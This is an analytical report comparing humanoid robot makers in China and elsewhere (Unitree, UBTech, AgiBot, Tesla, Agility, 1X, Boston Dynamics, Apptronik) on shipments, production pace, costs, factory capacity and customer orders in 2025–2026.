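Unitree, based in Hangzhou, became known for four-legged robots and listed its shares in Shanghai in August 2026. Its main humanoid, the G1, is about 1.3 metres tall. Unitree launched it in May 2024 at a lower price than its full-size H1, and it also costs less to make, according to *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026).

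Unitree's accounts give a better idea of production costs than anything Figure has published. Unitree's revenue from humanoids was 868 million yuan in 2025, or about 158,000 yuan ($23,000) for each of the 5,500 it shipped. Its gross margin on them, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 63%, so the average humanoid cost about 58,000 yuan ($8,500) to make.

That is less than half of Adcock's target of $20,000 to $30,000, but the robots are very different. A G1 is about the height of an eight-year-old child, and the basic version has no working fingers. Figure 03's hands contain many motors and sensors.

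The prospectus also shows that the number of robots shipped can differ from the number sold. Unitree sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). If all of the 5,500 or more it shipped in 2025 were sales, it sold at most 132 in 2023 and 2024 combined. Those 132 would have had to bring in 110 million yuan, or about 835,000 yuan each, five times the 2025 average. More likely, Unitree had not yet booked some of its 2025 shipments as sales, or used some of the robots itself.

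Counterpoint estimated that Unitree shipped more than 7,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, already more than in all of 2025. Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, counted 5,900, according to GDN Online. Unitree's revenue can be used to partially check these estimates. The company took in 1.15 billion yuan from all its products in those six months. If two-thirds of that came from humanoids, up from about half in 2025, the average price would be 110,000 yuan for 7,000 robots, 30% less than the year before, or 130,000 yuan for 5,900 robots, 18% less. Either Unitree's average price fell sharply, perhaps because it sold more of its cheaper models, or Counterpoint's estimate is too high.

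Unitree sells mainly to universities, research institutes, technology companies and developers, and its robots also perform on stage. No single customer accounted for more than about 3% of its revenue in 2025, and 44% of its main business revenue came from abroad. By the end of that year, it had not put its own general-purpose AI models into its robots on a large scale. That may suit researchers, who can use a G1 to test new software even if it can't do household chores. Figure is trying to sell robots that can do those chores, which partly explains why its robots have taken longer to reach customers.

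### UBTech, Leju and the next tier

UBTech, a Shenzhen company listed in Hong Kong, makes the closest Chinese equivalent to the Figure 03. Its Walker S robots are adult-sized and designed for factories, and the Walker S2 is about 1.76 metres tall. Carmakers and electronics manufacturers are its main customers. UBTech shipped about 1,000 humanoids in 2025 by Omdia's count and nearly as many in the first half of 2026 by Counterpoint's.

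In the third quarter, UBTech's share rose from 4.4% to 19.8%, or about 3,200 robots. INFOX.ru linked the increase to a new series of lifelike "bionic" robots that interact with visitors. UBTech's total is therefore a poor measure of how many robots it has placed in factories.

UBTech's management has raised its 2026 shipment forecast for the Walker S from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. If 2,000 of the third-quarter robots were bionic ones and all the others UBTech shipped that year were Walker S robots, it would have shipped about 2,100 Walker S robots by the end of September and would need to ship another 2,900 in three months to reach 5,000.

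Counterpoint estimated that Leju, also from Shenzhen, shipped 650 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Many of its roughly adult-sized Kuavo robots go to centres that produce training data, typically by having people guide robots through tasks repeatedly.

It is unclear whether Leju is growing. Omdia put Leju's 2025 shipments at 150 to 500, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*. The China Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, an industry group, counted more than 2,000, CNMRA reported, but it may have included the small educational humanoids that Leju also sells. Leju's pace in 2026 was at least 2.6 times Omdia's figure but about a third below the alliance's. In May, the exchange accepted Leju's application to list its shares, according to Xinhua's *China's Unitree launches IPO process amid humanoid robotics boom* (2026), so audited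 sales figures may show whether it is growing.

Two other companies now ship more than Leju. Galbot, whose robots have two arms on a wheeled base, shipped over 1,100 in the first half and about 800 in the third quarter. Some of these robots fetch medicines in pharmacies under a partnership with the delivery company Meituan. Booster Robotics, which makes small humanoids for education and robot football, shipped about 850 in the third quarter.

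The table compares the four main companies. The 2025 numbers come from Omdia, except for Unitree's own count and the alliance's higher number for Leju. The 2026 numbers come from Counterpoint, with its third-quarter percentages converted into numbers of robots.

| Maker | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Main humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,168 | 9,700 | 4,600 | Half-size X2, wheeled G2 |
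| Unitree | Over 5,500 | Over 7,000 | 4,200 | Half-size G1 |
| UBTech | 1,000 | 970 | 3,200 | Adult-sized Walker S, visitor robots |
| Leju | 150–500, or over 2,000 | 650 | Under 800 | Adult-sized Kuavo |

### From yearly output back to a rate

Dividing the hours in a period by the number of robots shipped gives an average pace that already includes nights, weekends and breakdowns. AgiBot shipped about 14,300 robots in the 6,552 hours from January to September 2026:

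6,552 hours ÷ 14,300 robots ≈ 0.46 hours, or one robot every 27 minutes

Unitree averaged one robot every 35 minutes over the same nine months, and UBTech averaged one every 42 minutes in the third quarter. Figure averaged about one every three hours between late April and late July. Averaged around the clock, all three Chinese companies therefore exceeded for months the one-per-hour rate that Figure demonstrated for an unknown length of time. AgiBot also shipped more robots in those nine months than the 12,000 a year that Figure has given as its first line's capacity.

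These averages combine all of a company's models and production lines, so they are not cycle times. If AgiBot worked only one eight-hour shift on weekdays, its lines together had to finish a robot every six or seven minutes. Ten lines could do that with cycle times of over an hour.

### Worldwide totals

Nobody has a definitive count of humanoids shipped worldwide. The table lists the main estimates, including Counterpoint Research's for 2025, from *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2025); IDC's for the first half of 2026, as Gasgoo reported it; and the alliance's for the same months, from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

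| Period | Robots | Who counted | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 13,000 | Omdia | Shipments worldwide |
| 2025 | 16,000 | Counterpoint | Installations worldwide |
| 2025 | About 20,000 | Industry alliance | Shipments by Chinese makers only |
| First half of 2026 | About 19,100 | Smart Analytics Global | Shipments worldwide |
| First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 | Counterpoint | Shipments worldwide |
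| First half of 2026 | Nearly 25,000 | IDC | Shipments worldwide |
| First half of 2026 | Over 30,000 | Industry alliance | Shipments by Chinese makers only |
| January to September 2026 | Over 38,000 | Counterpoint | Shipments worldwide |

In August, Counterpoint forecast more than 50,000 humanoid robots for 2026. The industry would reach that total with 12,000 in the fourth quarter, 25% fewer than in the third.

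Smart Analytics Global's and Counterpoint's totals for the first half of 2026 differ by 2,900 robots. Counterpoint counted 1,300 more robots from AgiBot and at least 1,100 more from Unitree. These two companies, the biggest makers, account for over 80% of the gap, so overlooked small makers don't explain most of it. Both firms rank the same five companies in the same order, as Forbes pointed out, but they differ on which of the leaders' robots to include.

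IDC counted 8,600 robots from AgiBot, fewer than Counterpoint did, but its total is higher because it counted about 4,000 more from other makers. It may cover more companies or define a humanoid more broadly.

Estimates of China's share also seem to conflict. Smart Analytics Global found that Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, while IDC gave China 77.9%. IDC probably counted robots delivered in China rather than robots made by Chinese companies. If it had counted by maker, companies outside China would have shipped about 5,500 robots in six months, roughly ten times the maximum implied by Smart Analytics Global's figures. The alliance's estimate that Chinese makers exported about 30% of their humanoids in 2025 fits this reading.

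A third difference is whether counts include robots that never leave the company that built them. Morgan Stanley's forecasts cover only sales to outside customers and exclude prototypes, trials before an order and internal use, according to an article on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the bank expected sales of around 28,000 humanoids in China in 2026. By Counterpoint's count, the top five makers had shipped more than that by September, although some went abroad.

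### Figure's place

The rule on internal use affects Figure more than any large Chinese maker because most of Figure's robots have stayed on its own campus. Based on Adcock's June chart, BotQ built between about 640 and 790 Figure 03s in the first half of 2026. The range depends on how many of the earlier robots were built in 2025. If Counterpoint had counted them all as shipments, Figure would have had about 3% of the world market and competed with Leju for fifth place. If only robots at customers' sites counted, Figure's total might have been a few dozen.

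Smart Analytics Global must have left out at least some of Figure's robots, because its data imply a total of fewer than 600 for all companies outside China, and BotQ alone produced more than that.

Every research firm counts a G1 that a university buys for an experiment, but some don't count a Figure 03 that Figure gives its own engineers for a similar experiment. The university's purchase shows that at least one buyer wanted the robot at that price, so the distinction is less arbitrary than it can seem.

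Few of the robots in the Chinese totals do the work Figure is aiming for. In 2025, more than 85% of humanoids worldwide went into performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to IDC (2026). Counterpoint estimates that 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. Together that is about 4,000 robots. Ethan Qi of Counterpoint said these industrial uses were still mainly experimental, INFOX.ru reported. China's lead in robots doing routine factory work is therefore smaller and harder to measure than its enormous lead in robots built and sold.

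### Local suppliers and low costs

An analyst quoted in the Shanghai Stock Exchange article credited China's "deep supply base for key components" with lowering costs. Unitree, for example, spent 794 million yuan on materials in 2025, according to its purchasing records. Half went on mechanical parts, such as machined, die-cast and plastic pieces, and most of the rest on electronics, wiring and batteries. The largest supplier received only 5% of the money, and Unitree keeps several sources for each type of material. Some of its main suppliers in recent years were in Shanghai and Ningbo, a few hours' drive from its base in Hangzhou.

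Like Figure, Unitree designs its own motors, gearboxes and joints and assembles the important units itself. It leaves simpler jobs, such as moulding plastic, winding motors and coating metal, to outside workshops. Those workshops already serve China's electronics and car industries, so Unitree can order more parts without buying the machines. The production machinery it owned at the end of 2025 had cost just 13 million yuan (under $2 million). Contract workers did most of the assembly.

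Unitree has also benefited from its four-legged robots, because it reuses joint, battery and software designs across its products. It sold 33,294 robot dogs from 2023 to 2025. A robot dog usually has 12 leg motors, so those sales included about 400,000 leg joints. Figure had produced a little over 9,000 actuators by April 2026. Unitree has therefore had far more opportunity to find faults, negotiate prices and recover the cost of its moulds.

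Imported materials make up about 20% of Unitree's purchases, and the company listed tighter American export controls as a risk in its prospectus. It also reported that prices for memory and other chips had risen sharply in early 2026.

### Whether China is building too many

In November 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots. It said more than 150 companies were making them and cautioned against a flood of very similar products that would leave less room for research.

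The sales figures support the concern about duplication. Global Times reported that China had over 140 makers. According to Counterpoint, five companies shipped 86% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, leaving about 3,100 for everyone else. Even if Chinese companies had made all of those, the other 135 would have averaged 23 robots each.

There is less evidence on unused factory capacity. IDC expected several leading Chinese companies to be able to make tens of thousands of robots a year by 2026. If only three of them could make 20,000 each, their combined capacity of 60,000 would exceed Counterpoint's forecast for the world. But expected capacity is a poor guide to what a factory can actually produce, as Figure's numbers show.

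AgiBot argues that it has customers for the robots it builds. It told Global Times that its results showed its ability to build robots on a large scale "and crucially, to deploy them effectively". The theme park and supermarket are examples of such deployment, but they account for only about 400 of its 20,000 robots.

Unitree has been more cautious, as companies selling shares have to be. It warned investors that weak or uneven demand could make it harder to use its capacity, and that makers could start competing on price if demand for rented robots cooled. Rental companies are a fragile source of demand because they buy robots for their novelty. If audiences lose interest, these companies may stop ordering new robots and sell their used ones.

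So far, Unitree's accounts show no buildup of unsold robots. Its stock of parts and finished goods grew 2.6-fold in 2025, while revenue grew 4.3-fold. It plans production around expected sales, plus a safety stock. Because it owns so little machinery, it could cut output without leaving an expensive factory idle. That will change somewhat once it builds the 624-million-yuan manufacturing base it planned to fund with its share sale, although it allotted more than three times as much to developing AI models.

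Unitree is one of the few profitable makers, so the others may be in a weaker position. Their prospects depend on whether factories and warehouses begin buying in large numbers before demand for performing robots fades. Counterpoint's analysts expect a more noticeable increase in industrial use in the first half of 2027, led by logistics companies, electronics manufacturers and carmakers.

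## How Tesla, 1X, Agility and other makers outside China compare

The gap between announced capacity and production is much wider outside China. Tesla is targeting a million humanoids a year from a single plant, about 20 times the number Counterpoint expects to ship worldwide in 2026, but it doesn't expect to produce at scale until late 2027. Agility Robotics has a factory designed to build 10,000 robots a year, but its accounts suggest that it delivered fewer than 100 in 2025. Figure built about 55 robots a week in the summer of 2026, which was a lot by comparison.

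### Tesla

Tesla plans to build its humanoid, Optimus, much as it builds cars, on large lines of specialised machinery. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Elon Musk said Optimus had gone into production on such a line in Fremont, California, where Tesla aims to make a million robots a year. Tesla makes almost all of the production equipment itself, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). It has also started building a second Optimus factory in Austin, Texas, with a far larger planned capacity.

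Starting a line is much easier than running it at full speed, and Musk doesn't expect production at scale until around the fourth quarter of 2027. He expects deliveries to customers outside Tesla around the end of that year. The first robots are meant for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs, and home use is meant to follow as output grows. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) noted that nearly everything Musk announced was a target rather than something Tesla had already delivered.

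Musk's earlier targets for Optimus help show how much weight to give these. In July 2024 he wrote on X that Tesla would have useful humanoids in low production for its own use in 2025 and, he hoped, in high production for other companies in 2026. In January 2025 he said Tesla's internal plan was for about 10,000 robots that year, but he doubted it would reach that number and expected several thousand. In January 2026 he said Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing any material work in Tesla's factories.

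Tesla's target for deliveries to other companies has therefore slipped by about a year in the 28 months since the July 2024 post. The end of 2026 was then about 29 months away, and the end of 2027 is now about 13 months away, so the wait has shrunk by only 16 months in 28. At that rate, the first outside deliveries would come in the autumn of 2028. This projection is crude because it uses only two dates, and Tesla now has a production line, which it didn't have in 2024. But it is a better guide than assuming the date won't slip again.

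Tesla is also aiming for a low production cost. 凤凰网 reported that Optimus's production cost was approaching the expected cost of the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, which sells from $29,990. If Tesla profits on the Cybercab at that price, the robot would cost less than about $30,000 to build, close to Adcock's target for Figure. Like Adcock's target, that cost depends on a production volume that Tesla has yet to reach.

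### 1X

1X, a California-based company with Norwegian roots, started with the home market, which Tesla is leaving until later. It opened orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, and promised the first American deliveries in 2026. 1X said an employee could, with the owner's permission, remotely guide NEO through chores it hadn't learned. This meant the company could sell a home robot before its AI could do all the housework. Adcock has said he won't do that with Figure's robot.

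This was later than 1X had planned. In March 2025 its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said the company would begin testing the robot in a few hundred to a few thousand homes by the end of that year.

An order for a NEO is weak evidence of a sale, because the buyer only had to put down a refundable $200, 1% of the price. The largest commitment came in December 2025 from the Swedish investment group EQT, which agreed to make up to 10,000 NEOs available to companies in its portfolio between 2026 and 2030. The full 10,000 would average 2,000 a year, about two-thirds of Figure's summer pace. However, 10,000 is the maximum, and EQT's venture arm is a shareholder in 1X.

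Outsiders can't easily check how many of these orders have become working robots. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) noted that 1X, Apptronik and Figure are private and haven't disclosed their finances. Smart Analytics Global's implied total of fewer than 600 robots for all makers outside China in the first half of 2026 doesn't resolve the question, because a count that missed some of Figure's robots may have missed some of 1X's too.

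### Agility's filings

Agility, based in Oregon, has published far more than the others because the merger that took it public required it to file its accounts with the American securities regulator. Rojas (2026) reported in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* that on 5 November 2026 Agility became the first company in the United States to list its shares with humanoid robots as its whole business. It merged with a SPAC, a listed shell company that raises money to buy a private one, and the deal brought in about $465 million before expenses.

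Agility's robot, Digit, mostly carries plastic storage boxes in warehouses and factories. Agility builds Digit at RoboFab, a plant in Salem, Oregon, that the company designed to make up to 10,000 robots a year, according to The Robot Report.

In July 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Agility would roll out hundreds of Digits, then thousands the following year, on the way to 10,000. But Agility's accounts show net sales of $1.78 million for 2025, including $1.55 million from selling robots outright, according to *Agility Robotics*, a venture investor's analysis (Sankar, 2026). One buyer agreed to pay $1.05 million for five robots, or $210,000 each. At that price, the outright sales come to about seven robots.

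Agility also rents out robots, which stay on its own books. Sankar calculated that it moved about $10 million worth of robots from stock to its rental fleet in 2025. The parts for each Digit 4, the current model, cost about $125,000, according to 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), so $10 million is 80 robots at most, and fewer once labour is included. Together with the seven it sold, Agility delivered fewer than 90 robots, less than 1% of RoboFab's stated capacity.

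The published counts for individual customers, collected in Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), are lower still. Agility's October 2026 slides list three Digits at the logistics company GXO, which uses them at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Schaeffler, a maker of bearings and car parts, says it has three, while the slides show eight. Press reports say Toyota's Canadian subsidiary has contracted for seven and was deploying three in April. That makes between nine and 18 robots at the three best-documented customers. Amazon, which invested in Agility in 2022 and tested Digit for years, was no longer on the list of active commercial customers by June 2026, 钛媒体 reported.

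In the first half of 2026, Agility's revenue was only $174,362, with no robot sales at all. Agility's planned rent for the next model is $8,500 a month. At that rate, the whole amount would pay for about three and a half robots for six months:

$174,362 ÷ ($8,500 × 6 months) ≈ 3.4 robots

Agility had more robots than that at customers' sites, so either many were in trials that earned little or customers paid much less than $8,500.

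### What Digit does for the money

GXO has publicly confirmed the longest record of paid humanoid work. By November 2025, about 17 months after the Flowery Branch project began, Digit had moved 100,000 totes there. 钛媒体 calculated an average of 196 totes a day for the whole site and compared it with the output of one human worker on a single shift. Figure's robots at BMW, doing a different job, loaded about 72 parts an hour. At that pace, one robot would load 196 parts in under three hours. Digit's low total could mean that it is slow, sits idle for much of the day, or has little to carry. Neither GXO nor Agility has published totes per robot per hour, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

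Idle time matters because the rent is fixed. Sankar estimated that a Digit at $8,500 a month becomes as cheap as warehouse labour only if it works about 330 hours a month, or roughly two shifts. 钛媒体 estimated that a typical Digit works between 720 and 2,400 hours a year, or 60 to 200 a month. It based this on the 65,000 operating hours Agility has reported across all its customers and on a guess that each site has three to five robots and has run them for one or two years. If the guess is about right, even a Digit working 200 hours a month falls well short of the break-even point, and Sankar's comparison already assumes that Digit works as fast as a person.

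GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that the company has not yet made a return on humanoids and expects that to take a couple more years. GXO still agreed in October 2026 to put Digits in two more warehouses from early 2027. The repeat order is therefore better evidence of GXO's hopes for later robots than of the current robot's value.

### Digit 5 and the order for 1,000

Those hopes depend on Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026. Agility has built about ten of them, and the launch date has already slipped. Its merger filing the same month gave the end of 2026, according to 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026). At an investor day a month later, Agility said early customers would get theirs in the first half of 2027 and everyone else would have to wait until the end of that year or early 2028.

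In the filing, Agility also forecast about 800 Digit 5s at work in 2027, 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035, Crowe reported. Agility made this forecast before it announced the delay. The 2027 figure is probably out of date, because general sales start only at the end of that year and nearly all of the 800 robots would have to go to early customers.

Agility says it has more than $300 million in committed orders, all from one unnamed customer, for 1,000 robots on a three-year rental contract. GeekWire noted that the total depends on Agility hitting certain milestones. According to 钛媒体, Digit 5 has to perform agreed tasks at agreed speeds, and each task it achieves releases another batch of robots. The customer is also a related party, which usually means an owner or someone else with close ties to the business. It receives warrants, or rights to buy Agility shares, as the robots go into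 service. Related parties already accounted for 64% of Agility's sales in 2025.

The order still has value. Tying each batch to performance is prudent for the customer and protects Agility from having to deliver robots that can't do the work. But the order indicates only what Agility could earn if Digit 5 succeeds, and it isn't evidence that Digit 5 will succeed.

### Boston Dynamics and Hyundai

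Boston Dynamics has worked on walking robots longer than any of its rivals here. For years it built its humanoid, Atlas, only for research, but in January 2026 it showed a version for sale. Its majority owner, the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, plans a factory in the American state of Georgia that would make 30,000 Atlas robots a year by 2028, aibrief (2026) reported. If it ran around the clock, the factory would have to finish one every 17 or 18 minutes.

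By May 2026, Boston Dynamics had shipped Atlas robots to a Hyundai centre that prepares them for factory work and to Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory. It had committed the rest of the year's production, so further customers would have to wait until early 2027. How much demand this shows depends on how many robots the company planned to make. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind is a research partner, so these shipments, like the Figure 03s that Figure delivers to its own teams, may not reflect demand from outside customers.

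Hyundai's advantage is that it can use the robots in its own car plants. It intends to start Atlas on parts sequencing in 2028, the job BMW gave the Figure 03 in June 2026, and to have it assembling components by 2030. Since the factory's target date is also 2028, Hyundai would be expanding production while still learning how well the robots do the first job. None of Boston Dynamics' deadlines for large-scale production has passed yet.

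### Apptronik

Apptronik, a Texas company, relies on a contract manufacturer to produce its Apollo humanoid in volume. In February 2025 it announced that Jabil, an American company that makes electronics and other goods for many brands, would build Apollo and try it out in its own plants.

Apptronik's largest prospect is GXO, which also rents Digits. On 12 November 2026, GXO signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 Apollos over four years, with the first to start work in North America in late 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies. The two companies had already tried Apollo on more than 50 warehouse tasks at Apptronik's test site. A letter of intent does not normally oblige anyone to buy.

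Even if GXO takes all 1,000 robots over four years, the order averages 250 a year, or about one every working day, which is roughly Figure's pace before its 2026 increase. At its summer pace, BotQ would need about 18 weeks to build that many.

GXO also has an agreement with a third humanoid maker, Reflex Robotics. GXO can let the three compete and keep the best, so adding together their prospects there could count the same demand more than once.

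### Capacity, output and customers

In the table, a blank cell does not mean zero. It means that there is no firm number to put there.

| Maker | Capacity or target, robots a year | Built | At customers | Orders and plans to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 12,000 (first line) | Over 1,000 Figure 03s | 40 at BMW, by Sacra's unconfirmed count | |
| Tesla | 1 million (Fremont target) | | None outside Tesla | |
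| 1X | | | | Up to 10,000 by 2030 (EQT) |
| Agility | 10,000 (design) | About ten Digit 5s and dozens of Digit 4s | 9–18 at three main customers | 1,000, with conditions |
| Boston Dynamics | 30,000 (planned for 2028) | | | All of 2026 production |
| Apptronik | | | | Up to 1,000 (GXO letter of intent) |

Tesla, Agility and Boston Dynamics aim for a combined capacity of more than a million robots a year. Published counts of robots at customers outside China total fewer than 60, even with Sacra's 40. The true number is certainly higher, since several table cells are blank, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to match that capacity.

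Many of the buyers are also owners or partners of the makers. Agility's 1,000 robots would go to a related party, EQT has a stake in 1X, and Hyundai owns most of Boston Dynamics. These buyers may have good reasons to want the robots, and often only they are patient enough to try an unfinished product. But they also gain if the maker looks successful, so their orders are weaker evidence of demand than GXO's decision to return to Agility.

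### Building before there are orders

Figure and Tesla are investing in production before they have the customers to match. The main benefit is a lower cost per robot. Agility's own estimates show how much volume matters. It expects the parts for a Digit 5 to cost $150,000 at launch, $75,000 once it makes 1,000 a year, and $30,000 at 10,000 a year. Between the last two, the cost falls by 60% as volume grows tenfold, which is the same as falling by about 24% each time volume doubles:

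($30,000 ÷ $75,000)^(1 ÷ log₂ 10) ≈ 0.76

A company that waits for orders may never get far down this curve, because its robots are too expensive to attract the orders that would make them cheaper. Building before orders arrive avoids this problem if buyers appear at the lower price.

Figure has mainly put its money into robots, and if nobody wants them it loses up to about $100 million on the first 1,000. Tesla is investing in machinery to build a million robots a year. It will own a lot of equipment made for one product if the design changes or the robots still can't do useful work at the end of 2027. Unitree, which owns very little production machinery, shows that a maker can ship thousands of humanoids without taking Tesla's risk.

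### Building to order

Agility is closer to building to order, which limits the number of unwanted robots. It still has to pay for the robots up front, because rent comes in month by month. At $150,000 each, the parts for 1,000 Digit 5s cost $150 million, and Sankar calculated that each robot would take about 21 months to earn back the cost of its parts. Sankar suggested that lenders might cover 80% of the total, leaving Agility to find $30 million. But before the merger, Agility's auditor had expressed substantial doubt that the company could stay in business for another year, and Agility had never borrowed against its robots.

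How quickly the customer takes the robots matters as much as how many it orders. If it takes all 1,000 within a year, Agility reaches the volume at which it expects parts to cost $75,000 per robot. If it takes 250 a year, the rate in GXO's letter to Apptronik, the same cost curve gives about $130,000, only slightly less than at launch. Conditions that release the robots in batches therefore protect both sides if the robot performs poorly, but they also make it harder for Agility to build it cheaply.

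### Using a contract manufacturer

A contract manufacturer already has buildings, purchasing staff and experience with mass production, and it can spread their cost over many clients. Apptronik can therefore plan for 1,000 robots without first building a factory like BotQ. In return, the manufacturer takes a margin and learns how to make the product. It also generally wants a stable design and predictable volume, which a young humanoid company can't easily offer. Figure said it avoided contract manufacturing so that it could control quality and change designs quickly.

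Agility may eventually use an outside factory as well as its own. Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, led a roughly $200 million investment in Agility as part of the listing. 钛媒体 describes Foxconn as a shareholder and a possible manufacturer and customer, and argues that Agility could lose part of its advantage once Foxconn learns to build humanoids.

Foxconn's purchasing power could help Agility sooner than its factories could. About 75% of Digit's nearly 6,000 parts come from American suppliers, which are often more expensive than Asian ones, and Agility is counting on cheaper parts to make its rental business profitable. Agility doesn't need a second factory yet, because RoboFab, at its design capacity, could have built all the robots Agility delivered in 2025 in about three days.
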